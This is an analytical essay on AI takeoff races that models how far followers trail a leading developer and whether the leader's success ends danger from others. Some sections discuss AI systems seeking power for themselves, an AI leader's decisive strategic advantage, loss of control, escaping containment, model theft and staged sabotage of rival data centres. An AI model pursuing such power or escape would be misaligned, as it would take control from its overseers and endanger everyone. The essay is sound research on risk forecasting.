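At the end of the takeoff, the follower that is three months behind has about half the leader's score, although its lag in months never changed. If progress had been steady, its gap would have been 0.17 throughout. In this model, half the score means that the follower's AI makes research about three times as fast as it was at the start of the takeoff, while the leader's makes it ten times as fast. It does not mean that the follower's AI is half as useful or half as dangerous.

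These figures depend on the assumed acceleration. If better models did not speed up research and only computing power grew, a three-month lag would become a gap of 0.25 at the end of an 18-month takeoff, half as large as in the table. The length of the takeoff matters less. When Gan doubles it to 36 months with the same growth in computing power and research productivity, a three-month lag still becomes a gap of 0.42. The second half of the index takes about four months instead of three, because nearly all of the extra time goes into the slow early part.

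All of these inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project and assumed the growth in computing power and the tenfold rise in research productivity. The length of this stretch of development is uncertain. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's forecasts for it have medians ranging from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### Can one project pull far ahead?

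The table takes the lag as given. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a real leader would keep, lengthen or lose its lead. Yudkowsky expected a local intelligence explosion, in which one AI would outgrow the rest of the world in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson expected many projects to improve together, each using the others' innovations.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson sets out what the local scenario requires. A very powerful set of undiscovered innovations in AI design must exist, and one team must find it first and keep it secret for long enough. Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this, including that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress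 did not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites give weaker support than his confident wording suggests.

Progress is lumpy when a few large discoveries account for most of it. Suppose two equally good projects each expect to gain 100 points of capability from independent discoveries that come at random times. If each discovery is worth one point, the gap between the projects will have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If each is worth 25 points, the standard deviation is about 71. So lumpy progress can give one of two equal projects a large lead by luck alone, whereas luck mostly averages out over many small discoveries. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that most innovation consists of many little things, with occasional bigger ones, and that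 academic progress, measured by citations, is not lumpy in any field.

Much of the evidence since then favours Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks both men's predictions against events up to about 2023, gives him the better record on three points that matter for the lead:

- Yudkowsky thought that AI systems would differ too much in design to exchange what they had learned. Most of the field has since settled on one design, the transformer, and researchers can even merge two versions of a model by averaging their parameters.
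- Yudkowsky expected improvements to one project to be of little use to others. An improvement to the transformer now helps with language, speech and images alike.
- Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Progress has instead depended on enormous increases in computing power.

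Yudkowsky did better on which technology would come first. He expected AI to arrive before scanned copies of human brains, and he dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising.

These results are strong evidence against a small team taking over the world, but weaker evidence against a large company doing so. If progress needs vast computing power, the company with the most of it has an advantage that others cannot copy from a paper. When rival systems share a design, every rival can also use a good idea as soon as it gets out, so the leader has a strong reason to keep it secret. None of this evidence comes from a period in which AI did most of the research, which is when Yudkowsky expected the explosion.

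In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual lag in a technology race with the length of the takeoff. He thought the nearest rival typically trails by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. In between, either outcome is possible. The argument for a single dominant project therefore depends on the lag being longer than the takeoff. In September 2026, the leading companies' rivals were roughly one to six months behind, near or below the short end of Bostrom's range. If the takeoff lasted 18 months, they would all start well before the leader finished.

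But a follower can start its takeoff before the leader finishes and still end well behind. In the table above, a follower six months behind has its own takeoff underway for the last twelve months of the leader's, yet ends with 0.29 to the leader's 1. It is probably better to compare the lag with the last, steep part of the takeoff, which takes only three or four months in both versions of the model.

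Christiano expects AI to improve in small steps, which would keep the runner-up close to the leader. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, and that many companies will invest in such systems because they are valuable. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily and the leader has changed often, which fits the idea of small steps. World output has not yet doubled within four years, so the economic part of his prediction remains untested.

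Kokotajlo (2019) accepted a gradual takeoff but argued that a lead could still be decisive. If progress runs ten times as fast as before, a one-year lead contains ten years of progress at the old speed, and in the past a ten-year lead could decide a conflict. The argument requires lags to shrink more slowly than progress speeds up. If rivals also copy ten times as fast, a one-year lead shrinks to about five weeks and gives no more advantage than a one-year lead did before.

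Since 2025, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have investigated whether AI could accelerate its own improvement through software alone, without new chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles twice, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and progress speeds up until it reaches some limit. If efficiency doubles once, the pace stays constant. If it rises by only half a doubling, each full doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the feedback dies away.

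*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report on whether early leads in AI last, draws on work by Eth and Davidson, who estimate that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. They think automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast. A follower six months behind has software half as efficient as the leader's at the old pace, but only a sixteenth as efficient at four times that pace.

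The evidence that AI has begun to speed up research is suggestive at best. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025, but more computing power or a change in training methods could also explain this.

### How a follower catches up

Kokotajlo's premise concerns how fast followers learn from the leader, and Gan's model makes this explicit. Each month, the follower's progress has two parts:

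follower's progress = a + δ × gap

Here a is the follower's own research. The other part is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month.

If the leader stops and a stays constant, the gap shrinks by a + δ × gap each month. Starting from a gap of G₀, its size after t months is:

gap = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. If u stands for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, then:

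catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind the leader. It has therefore been gaining 100/6, or 16.7, points a month. If 13.3 of these come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, δ is 13.3 percent and u is about 3.9. After the leader stops, the follower closes the first 50 points in just under four months. By then diffusion has fallen by half, and the follower gains only 10 points a month. As the gap approaches zero, its monthly gain falls toward the 3.4 points from its own research, so the last 50 points take more than eight months. Closing the whole gap takes about twelve months, twice the original six-month lead.

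A follower that relied entirely on its own research would not slow down in this way, and at constant speed it would close a six-month lead in six months. The more a follower depends on copying, the longer it takes to overtake a leader that has paused. The leader can therefore pause for longer than the length of its lead without being overtaken, but only if the follower is mostly copying.

Gan's model takes two inputs from the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. Gan then works out how much diffusion would make the two consistent. Diffusion must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight. In the full model, where computing power grows, a six-month lead requires 81 percent at the start. Nobody has measured this share. It implies a very weak follower, whose own research equals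 what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce.

A stronger follower catches up much sooner. With as much computing power as the leader, and without copying anything, Gan's follower erases a six-month lead in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because the follower has more computing power now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader makes no progress. If both advance at full speed, the equations predict that the follower will be at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1. The follower's lag shrinks from six months to about five, but its capability gap grows about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.64.

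Diffusion cannot hold the gap down because δ stays the same while the leader's speed, v, rises 28-fold during the takeoff. If v were constant and greater than a, the gap would settle at (v − a)/δ, where the follower learns just enough each month to keep pace. During the takeoff, that level rises much faster than the gap itself. If δ rose in proportion to v, the gap would stay much smaller. The model's support for Kokotajlo therefore rests on his own premise that diffusion does not speed up with the leader.

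δ may not stay constant during a takeoff. A follower could use its own AI to read everything published about the leader's system, work out how it works and test guesses quickly. Other channels probably won't speed up as much, because an employee still needs months to change jobs and a company still decides when to release a model. My best guess is that copying would speed up less than research, although there is no data from a real takeoff to confirm this.

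If so, the leader's share of the monthly risk would rise as the takeoff went on. For example, if hazard doubled with every 0.1 on the capability index, the leader in the race above would be about one and a half times as dangerous as the follower at the start and almost 90 times as dangerous at the end. A forecast based only on the leader could be poor for the early months and quite good for the last few.

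### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Computing power is the most obvious advantage a leader can have. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, argues that more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that this feedback loop will strengthen as AI does more of the research. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study projecting that America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls.

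Even with an elevenfold advantage in computing power, the leader would face a stronger rival than the follower in Gan's main calibration. At the same capability, the rival's own research would run at about 0.3 times the leader's pace, compared with 0.13 for Gan's follower. In the closest case Gan calculates, the pace is 0.27 and the follower erases a six-month lead in about nine months instead of twelve. This comparison is rough because the elevenfold figure describes two countries, while the model describes two developers.

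Secrecy reduces diffusion. In Gan's model, if the leader halves the fraction of the gap that leaks each month, the follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Around the starting values, a 10 percent cut in either the leak rate or the follower's research speed adds about 0.6 months, so guarding research methods and restricting a rival's chips have similar effects in the model. The model does not include the cost of either.

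Profits can also widen a lead if the leader reinvests them. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead in AI that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, adoption and hardware. In the model, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, better technology encourages wider use, and higher income pays for more hardware.

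When hardware is plentiful and neither gap feeds on itself, the lead grows if:

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

The left side is the product of β, how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ, how strongly better technology increases use. The right side is the product of the rates at which the technology gap and the gap in use would each close if left alone. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at a rate of 0.2 a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows even though knowledge spreads quickly. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps close at 0.25 a year. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

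Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In 39 to 62 percent of them, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. The gaps closed in only 20 to 24 percent. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. Whether a lead grows or fades seems to depend mainly on the strength of the feedback, while its initial size affects how wide the gap is by a given year.

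These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which parameter values Sytsma sampled. The parameter for how strongly the technology gap feeds on itself was drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in more than 60 percent of the draws. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive value. A reader who doubts that AI progress feeds on itself so strongly would expect far fewer hundredfold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under human control, and it measures income rather than danger.

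Reinvesting profits is also slow. A shorter article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap when AI progress feeds on itself and about fourteen and a half when it does not. Sytsma's sources put the time to build a data centre at 15 months to five and a half years, and a chip factory takes even longer. Most of the money a leader earned during an 18-month takeoff would come too late to buy computing power it could use before the takeoff ended. The computing capacity it had already built or ordered when the takeoff began would matter more.

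On the other side, distillation lets a follower train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have done this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that this lets them approach the frontier at a fraction of the cost. But distillation requires access to the leader's model. If the leader kept its best system in-house during a takeoff, rivals could copy only its last released model, and they would still need enough computing power to train on the answers.

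Stealing the model itself would close the gap at once. The follower would then have to make further progress with its own resources and whatever continued to leak. In Gan's equations, if the follower steals the leader's model after month 12, it reaches about 0.47 by the time the leader finishes, only moderately better than the 0.36 it would have reached without the theft. If it steals the model a month before the leader finishes, it reaches almost 0.8. A late theft therefore helps a follower that can't keep up by itself much more than an early theft does. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could stay level even after an early theft.

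A leader can regain its lead after the follower overtakes it. In one of Gan's cases, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it after 12. The follower then slows down because it has nobody left to copy, and the leader resumes and still finishes first, in month 39.6.

Publication and staff moves are harder to quantify. A paper gives every rival the same idea, but each still needs the computing power to use it. An employee who changes companies can bring practical knowledge that papers omit, such as which experiments failed. Both narrow differences in method more than differences in hardware. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match leading American models in early 2025 at much lower cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that such efficiency gains can close a capability gap without closing the infrastructure gap.

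Anthropic presents two scenarios for 2028 that correspond to these opposing forces. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, and American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, these channels stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. At the end of the leader's takeoff, a follower three months behind would score 0.49 on Gan's index, and one 12 months behind would score 0.10. A follower 24 months behind would not yet have begun its own takeoff.

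Anthropic competes with the companies whose access it wants to restrict, and the policies it recommends would protect its position. The essay states that a 12-to-24-month lead may be possible if governments act, but does not derive that figure from a model. Executives at Chinese companies name computing power as a main constraint, which supports part of the argument. However, the lags measured so far, including Kimi K3's, are closer to the second scenario.

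### Signs of which side is winning

The most direct sign is how the follower's lag in time and its gap in capability change together. If the lag stays constant while the gap in index points grows, the leader is accelerating and followers are not copying any faster. If both shrink, followers are catching up through diffusion or their own research. A shrinking lag alone does not show this, since in Gan's race the lag falls by about a month while the gap grows elevenfold. These comparisons should include unreleased models wherever outside inspectors have access to them, because a leader that is pulling ahead may stop releasing its best work.

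Forecasters can also record how long rivals take to reproduce a new ability. GPT-5.5 completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview. If these delays shorten as research speeds up, Kokotajlo's premise is failing. If they stay at several months while the leader's progress doubles in speed, the leader makes twice as much progress during each delay as it did before.

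Interruptions to diffusion or to the leader's own progress would show how much a follower depends on copying. If a leader blocks distillation or keeps a model in-house and its rival soon slows down, much of the rival's progress was coming from diffusion. A long pause by the leader would be an even better test. A follower that mostly copies should close the gap quickly at first and then slow down, while one with strong research of its own should reach and pass the leader's level at a steady or rising speed.

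The source of a growing lead affects how long others have to respond. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast economies put AI to use, how much they invest in hardware and how much experience from use improves the models. He also simulates a follower that waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then acts strongly to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion. This prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the lead came from use and investment, but in only 12 percent of cases where AI progress sped up further AI progress. If AI did a rising share of research and the same computing power produced faster progress, that would therefore be a more urgent sign than rising profits.

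## Judging whether the leader's success ends the danger from others

In Gan's race, a follower that starts six months behind has covered only about a third of its own takeoff when the leader finishes. If the leader finishes safely, a forecaster has to decide whether the rest of the follower's takeoff is still dangerous. This decision can change the total risk far more than a few months' error in measuring the lead. When Gan simulates a two-year joint pause, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent if the danger ends when the first developer finishes and 79 percent if it continues.

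### Two rules for when the danger ends

Under first-arrival closure, the danger from every developer ends when the first of them completes its takeoff. Under independent closure, the danger from each developer lasts until that developer completes its own takeoff. Gan uses first-arrival closure for his main results but calls it a "substantive termination assumption" that does not follow from his model. He suggests that a defensive intervention by the winner, for example, could justify it.

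First-arrival closure requires several conditions to hold together. The leader must control its finished system and be willing to use it against the danger from others. It must find every dangerous project, including secret ones, and either stop it or make its failures harmless. It must do this before any of them causes a catastrophe, and the effect must last as long as anyone could start again. If any condition fails, some of the followers' danger continues. Followers may still adopt the leader's safety methods, but that only reduces their danger.

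The leader may not have long to act. Under Gan's equations, if the follower carries on and keeps learning from the leader, it would pass the halfway point of its takeoff about two months after the leader finishes, and would finish after nine or ten months. If most of the follower's danger falls in the second half of its takeoff, as the leader's does in Gan's scenario, an intervention that takes six months to work would come too late to prevent much of it.

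### How a leader could end the danger

The usual argument that the leader's success would end the danger from others is that the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Nobody could then continue a dangerous project without that decision-maker's permission.

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether one or several AI systems will end up in control, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of how a modest lead could become decisive. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, the point from which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If its rival is six months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence while the rival is still three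 months short of the crossover.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on how far behind the rival is. When the leader finished, a rival four months behind would still be one month short of the crossover. A rival one month behind would have passed the crossover two months earlier and would need only one more month to finish. On these numbers, the September 2026 leader could perhaps have gained a decisive advantage over Moonshot or Google, but not over the other company in the leading pair.

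A leader could use its advantage in at least three ways, the first of which is force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. At the lower level, a state could overpower its rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure might be enough to reach this level. At the higher level, which the paper calls a strategic monopoly, nuclear weapons no longer protect the rivals, for example because AI can locate their submarines and mobile launchers. Only the higher level would let a leader safely dictate terms to a nuclear-armed state.

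The second way to end the danger from others is by agreement. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about how the race might end, includes two examples. In one story, the nuclear powers move all frontier development into a single data-centre complex that they inspect together. In another, a state that already has a decisive advantage gives it up and shares power over the future with everyone else. The leader would not need to conquer anyone, but the parties would need a way to detect secret projects.

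Gan's analysis of a joint pause shows how hard that could be. With his illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret restart in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so an agreement can deter rational governments and still offer little protection against a reckless one. As hardware grows during the pause, a cheater needs less time, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster. After about 19 months, the extra monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Gan models countries that have not finished their takeoffs, and a leader that had finished could probably monitor its rivals much better.

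The third is defence. The leader could use its system to fix the world's software, detect new diseases early and contain AI systems that escape, so that a follower's failure would no longer become a catastrophe. This is the only one of the three that deals with open-weight models already on thousands of computers.

### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would wait for a leader to reach such a position. A state that lost control of a very powerful AI would endanger everyone, and even if it kept control it would endanger its rivals, so they have a reason to stop the project. They expect a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would refrain from a bid for dominance because it would expect the others to disable its project.

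"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly drastic measures a rival could take against an AI developer. The rival would start by spying on the developer's staff and internal messages. It could then covertly damage a training run, using hackers or insiders to tamper with the data or the model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally it could bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction.

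If they are right, the leader might never finish, and neither closure rule would apply as it stands. Sabotage could also change who leads if it halted the leader long enough for a follower to catch up.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence is worth exploring but likely to be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware for the same capabilities, so rivals will find it harder to stop them by attacking a few large sites. Leading projects may also use AI to find and fix their own security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only remaining option, and a government that misjudged what was happening in a data centre could start a nuclear war. The paper adds that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces.

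Rivals also have to notice the project and react in time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* mentions that two years passed between a defector's disclosure of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme and foreign inspections. A similar delay would be longer than the takeoff in Gan's scenario.

The ease of sabotage also supports first-arrival closure. If a rival can cripple the leader's data centres, the leader can probably cripple the rival's without having to dominate the world. The leader would still risk retaliation, so this kind of closure is more plausible against a small state or a company than against a nuclear power.

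Some followers are in the leader's own country, where deterrence between states is mostly irrelevant. Five of the eight developers in Epoch's September table were American. If one of them finished safely and the US government was convinced of the danger, the government would not need a strategic advantage to order the other four to stop. Forecasters should therefore consider domestic and foreign followers separately.

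### Whether a lead becomes power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would bring military dominance, even if nobody sabotaged the leader. On their imagined scale of capability, a developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and rivals could stay close by copying or stealing the leader's model. They report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means they can resist the most capable state attackers.

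The need to manufacture weapons could also slow the leader down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. A country needs large numbers of weapons as well as good designs, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build those weapons quickly. This is a strong objection to the idea that the leader could dominate with drones or missile defences within a few months of the takeoff. It applies less to cyberattacks, which need no factories, and to defensive software, which the leader can distribute over the internet.

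A rapid takeoff could also turn a short lag into a gap of many levels, as in Gan's race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to remain in control of the leading AI, which very fast progress makes less likely.

For a forecaster, that reply mostly affects the earlier step of estimating the leader's own risk. The chance that the leader loses control belongs in that estimate, because the closure rules cover only what happens after the leader has finished safely. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the risk can return. A later system may be unsafe even if the first very capable one was safe, or the first system's owners may use it for their own ends after years of restraint. In those cases the leader's success ends the danger from followers but not from the leader, contrary to what first-arrival closure assumes.

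A leader might also be able to end the danger but choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It attacked neither country, and both built the bomb. This is not a close precedent, because the early American arsenal was too small to count as a decisive strategic advantage, but it suggests that forecasters should estimate the leader's willingness to act separately from its ability.

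### The race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest between a leader and a follower to three times: how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack (AT), how long the follower needs to build a defence (DT), and how far behind the follower is (LT). Their contestants are AI systems seeking power for themselves, but the same calculation works for a developer that uses its system to stop a rival.

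Both contestants first have to complete a takeoff of length TT. If the leader starts at time zero, it can attack at TT + AT at the earliest. The follower starts later and has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, so the attack succeeds if:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose takeoffs last 18 months, the follower is four months behind the leader, and the follower needs two months after its takeoff to build a defence. If the leader needs four months after its own takeoff to attack, it can strike in month 22. The follower finishes its takeoff that month and has no defence until month 24, so the attack succeeds. If the attack takes nine months instead, it comes in month 27, three months after the follower's defence is ready, and fails.

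To achieve first-arrival closure by force, the leader has to win this race against every dangerous follower. A leader with an attack time of four months would beat the rival four months behind, but not one only a month behind, which would have its defence ready in month 21. Whether the leader can end the danger therefore often depends on the nearest follower.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model them with normal distributions. In one of their examples, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, with small uncertainties, and the attacker prevails only 0.3 percent of the time. More uncertainty makes the result less clear-cut. If the averages are those of the four-month example above, with a standard deviation of two months for the attack and one month each for the lag and the defence, the attacker prevails 79 percent of the time.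 With an average lag of one month, that falls to 34 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be faster than defences, in which case the leader would win even with no lag. Their main evidence comes from computer security, where an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. They also expect an AI that is unsure whether it is ahead to be less willing to attack, because a better-placed rival might strike first. If they are right, frequent changes of leader like those of 2024 to 2026 would make a bid for dominance less likely.

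The model makes some important assumptions. It assumes that the follower starts on its defence only after its takeoff, but a nuclear-armed state already has a deterrent that the leader's attack would have to overcome. It also assumes that the contestants cannot bargain and that a finished defence works forever. The result depends only on timing, so it makes no difference how much stronger the leader is when it strikes. Bostrom thought that an accelerating takeoff would favour the leader because it widens the gap between the leader and the follower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether relative strength should determine the outcome. If it does, their model underestimates the leader's chances in a steep takeoff.

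### Are outcomes with many powers safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer if several AI systems ended up with power than if one did. They suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form coalitions with some of the rest, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between the systems could cancel this advantage.

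Their conclusion depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. The table compares one surviving system with ten independent ones.

| What a good outcome requires | One system, 10% chance | Ten systems, 10% each | One system, 90% chance | Ten systems, 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned system | 10% | 65% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| A majority of aligned systems | 10% | 0.01% | 90% | 99.8% |
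| Only aligned systems | 10% | almost zero | 90% | 35% |

Having many powers is much safer than having one if a single friendly system can protect humanity from nine hostile ones. But if any hostile system can kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease, having many is more dangerous at every level of alignment. The thought experiment also assumes that the systems are independent, which is doubtful if they share training methods.

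The guesses in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* favour cooperation more than they favour a large number of competing systems, so they support Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein less than they appear to. Its author guesses that an attempt to reach a world with one dominant nation would avoid an existential catastrophe a quarter of the time, and an attempt to reach one with several powers would do so three quarters of the time. The main reason for the difference is that the bid for dominance would be rushed and secretive. In some of the stories with several powers, the nations develop superintelligence in a single joint project, so there is only one leading AI.

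A forecaster cannot assume from either argument that followers are harmless because they balance the leader, since each follower still has to get through its own takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves note that more developers make it harder to detect and disable dangerous systems, and they doubt that adding developers would make humanity safer overall.

### Preparing for misuse before followers catch up

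Misuse gives the leader a different opportunity, because it can learn from its own progress what others will soon be able to do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of the falling cost of training AI. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. Each developer also gets better performance from the same computing power, so the largest ones can keep advancing the frontier. The leading developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else gets it later.

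In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. Governments and companies can use it to repair vulnerable systems, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner thinks this is more realistic than trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

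Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict limits on access because they expect attackers to keep the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. Toner also supports delaying the release of dangerous models, so they disagree mainly about how long such limits can work. It seems reasonable to assume in a forecast that restrictions lengthen the lag before others catch up, but not that they make it permanent.

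The defence is ready in time if:

time to build and install it < warning before the leader has the capability + follower's lag

If the best open-weight models are four months behind and there is no earlier warning, defenders can update software that installs its own fixes, such as a web browser, but they would struggle to protect every office computer. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited, but two months later the attack still spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Power and water systems are even harder to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues note that critical infrastructure can go years or even decades without a fix, because operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business.

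AI can speed up the search for flaws, but whether this helps the attacker or the defender depends on how thorough the search is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who argue that extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. The attacker needs at least one flaw that it has found and the defender has not:

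chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))^100

If both sides find 1 percent of the flaws on average, the attack succeeds 63 percent of the time. If they find 50 percent, it is almost certain to succeed. At 99 percent, the chance of success falls back to 63 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is about 10 percent. Better AI can therefore make software more dangerous before making it safer. A leader that gives its model to defenders first can help them through the dangerous middle range, but only if they also install the fixes.

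Four months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain became the first country to give a fully tested vaccine outside trials in December, almost eleven months later. Most of the world waited much longer. Governments have set a goal of developing future vaccines within 100 days, which would just fit into a four-month lag, but making and distributing enough doses would take more time. Biological defence therefore depends mainly on measures that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and broad-spectrum drugs, which governments can prepare before they know which pathogen to expect.

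An early warning can add more time than the lag does. Toner cites OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and argues that the buffer for that danger had already begun. The laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from models released later that year, so the warning came well before anyone had shown that the capability existed.

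A country is exposed to attack when it has too little time to prepare. If repairing its infrastructure takes 24 months, a four-month lag with no earlier warning leaves it exposed for 20. With a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each month, the risk over that period is about 9.5 percent. A year's warning would shorten the exposure to eight months and lower the risk to about 4 percent.

Toner warns that the buffer could be too short if a new technique suddenly made models that people had already downloaded much better at hacking, or if several dangers arrived at once during very fast progress. She does not apply the idea to loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Better computer security could make it harder for an AI to escape, but defences that work against criminals may not stop a system far better at finding weaknesses.

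### Using partial closure in a forecast

A forecaster doesn't have to choose one rule for every follower and every kind of catastrophe. The risk that remains from a follower after the leader has succeeded is roughly:

remaining risk = (1 − q) × r + q × (w + v)

Here r is the follower's risk if nobody stops it, and q is the chance that the leader intervenes successfully. The follower's risk before the intervention takes effect is w, and the risk from the intervention itself, such as a war, is v. A failed intervention could also cause a war, which would add to the total risk.

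Suppose a foreign follower has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if it carries on, and the leader has an even chance of stopping it. Suppose also that the follower's risk in the meantime is 3 percent and that the intervention adds 2 percentage points. The remaining risk is 12.5 percent, compared with zero if the leader's success ended the danger at once and 20 percent if it made no difference. For a domestic follower that a government could shut down by law, the chance of stopping it might be 90 percent and the risk added by intervening close to zero, which would leave a risk of 4.7 percent. If the intervention carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophic war, it would raise the total risk in either case.

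Many forecasters don't state which rule they use. A simple test is to add to the forecast a careless follower that reaches the dangerous stage a year after the leader finished. If the total risk hardly changes, the forecaster is assuming that the leader will stop that follower or make its failure harmless, and should be able to explain how.

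## Dividing the risk between leader and follower over a whole takeoff

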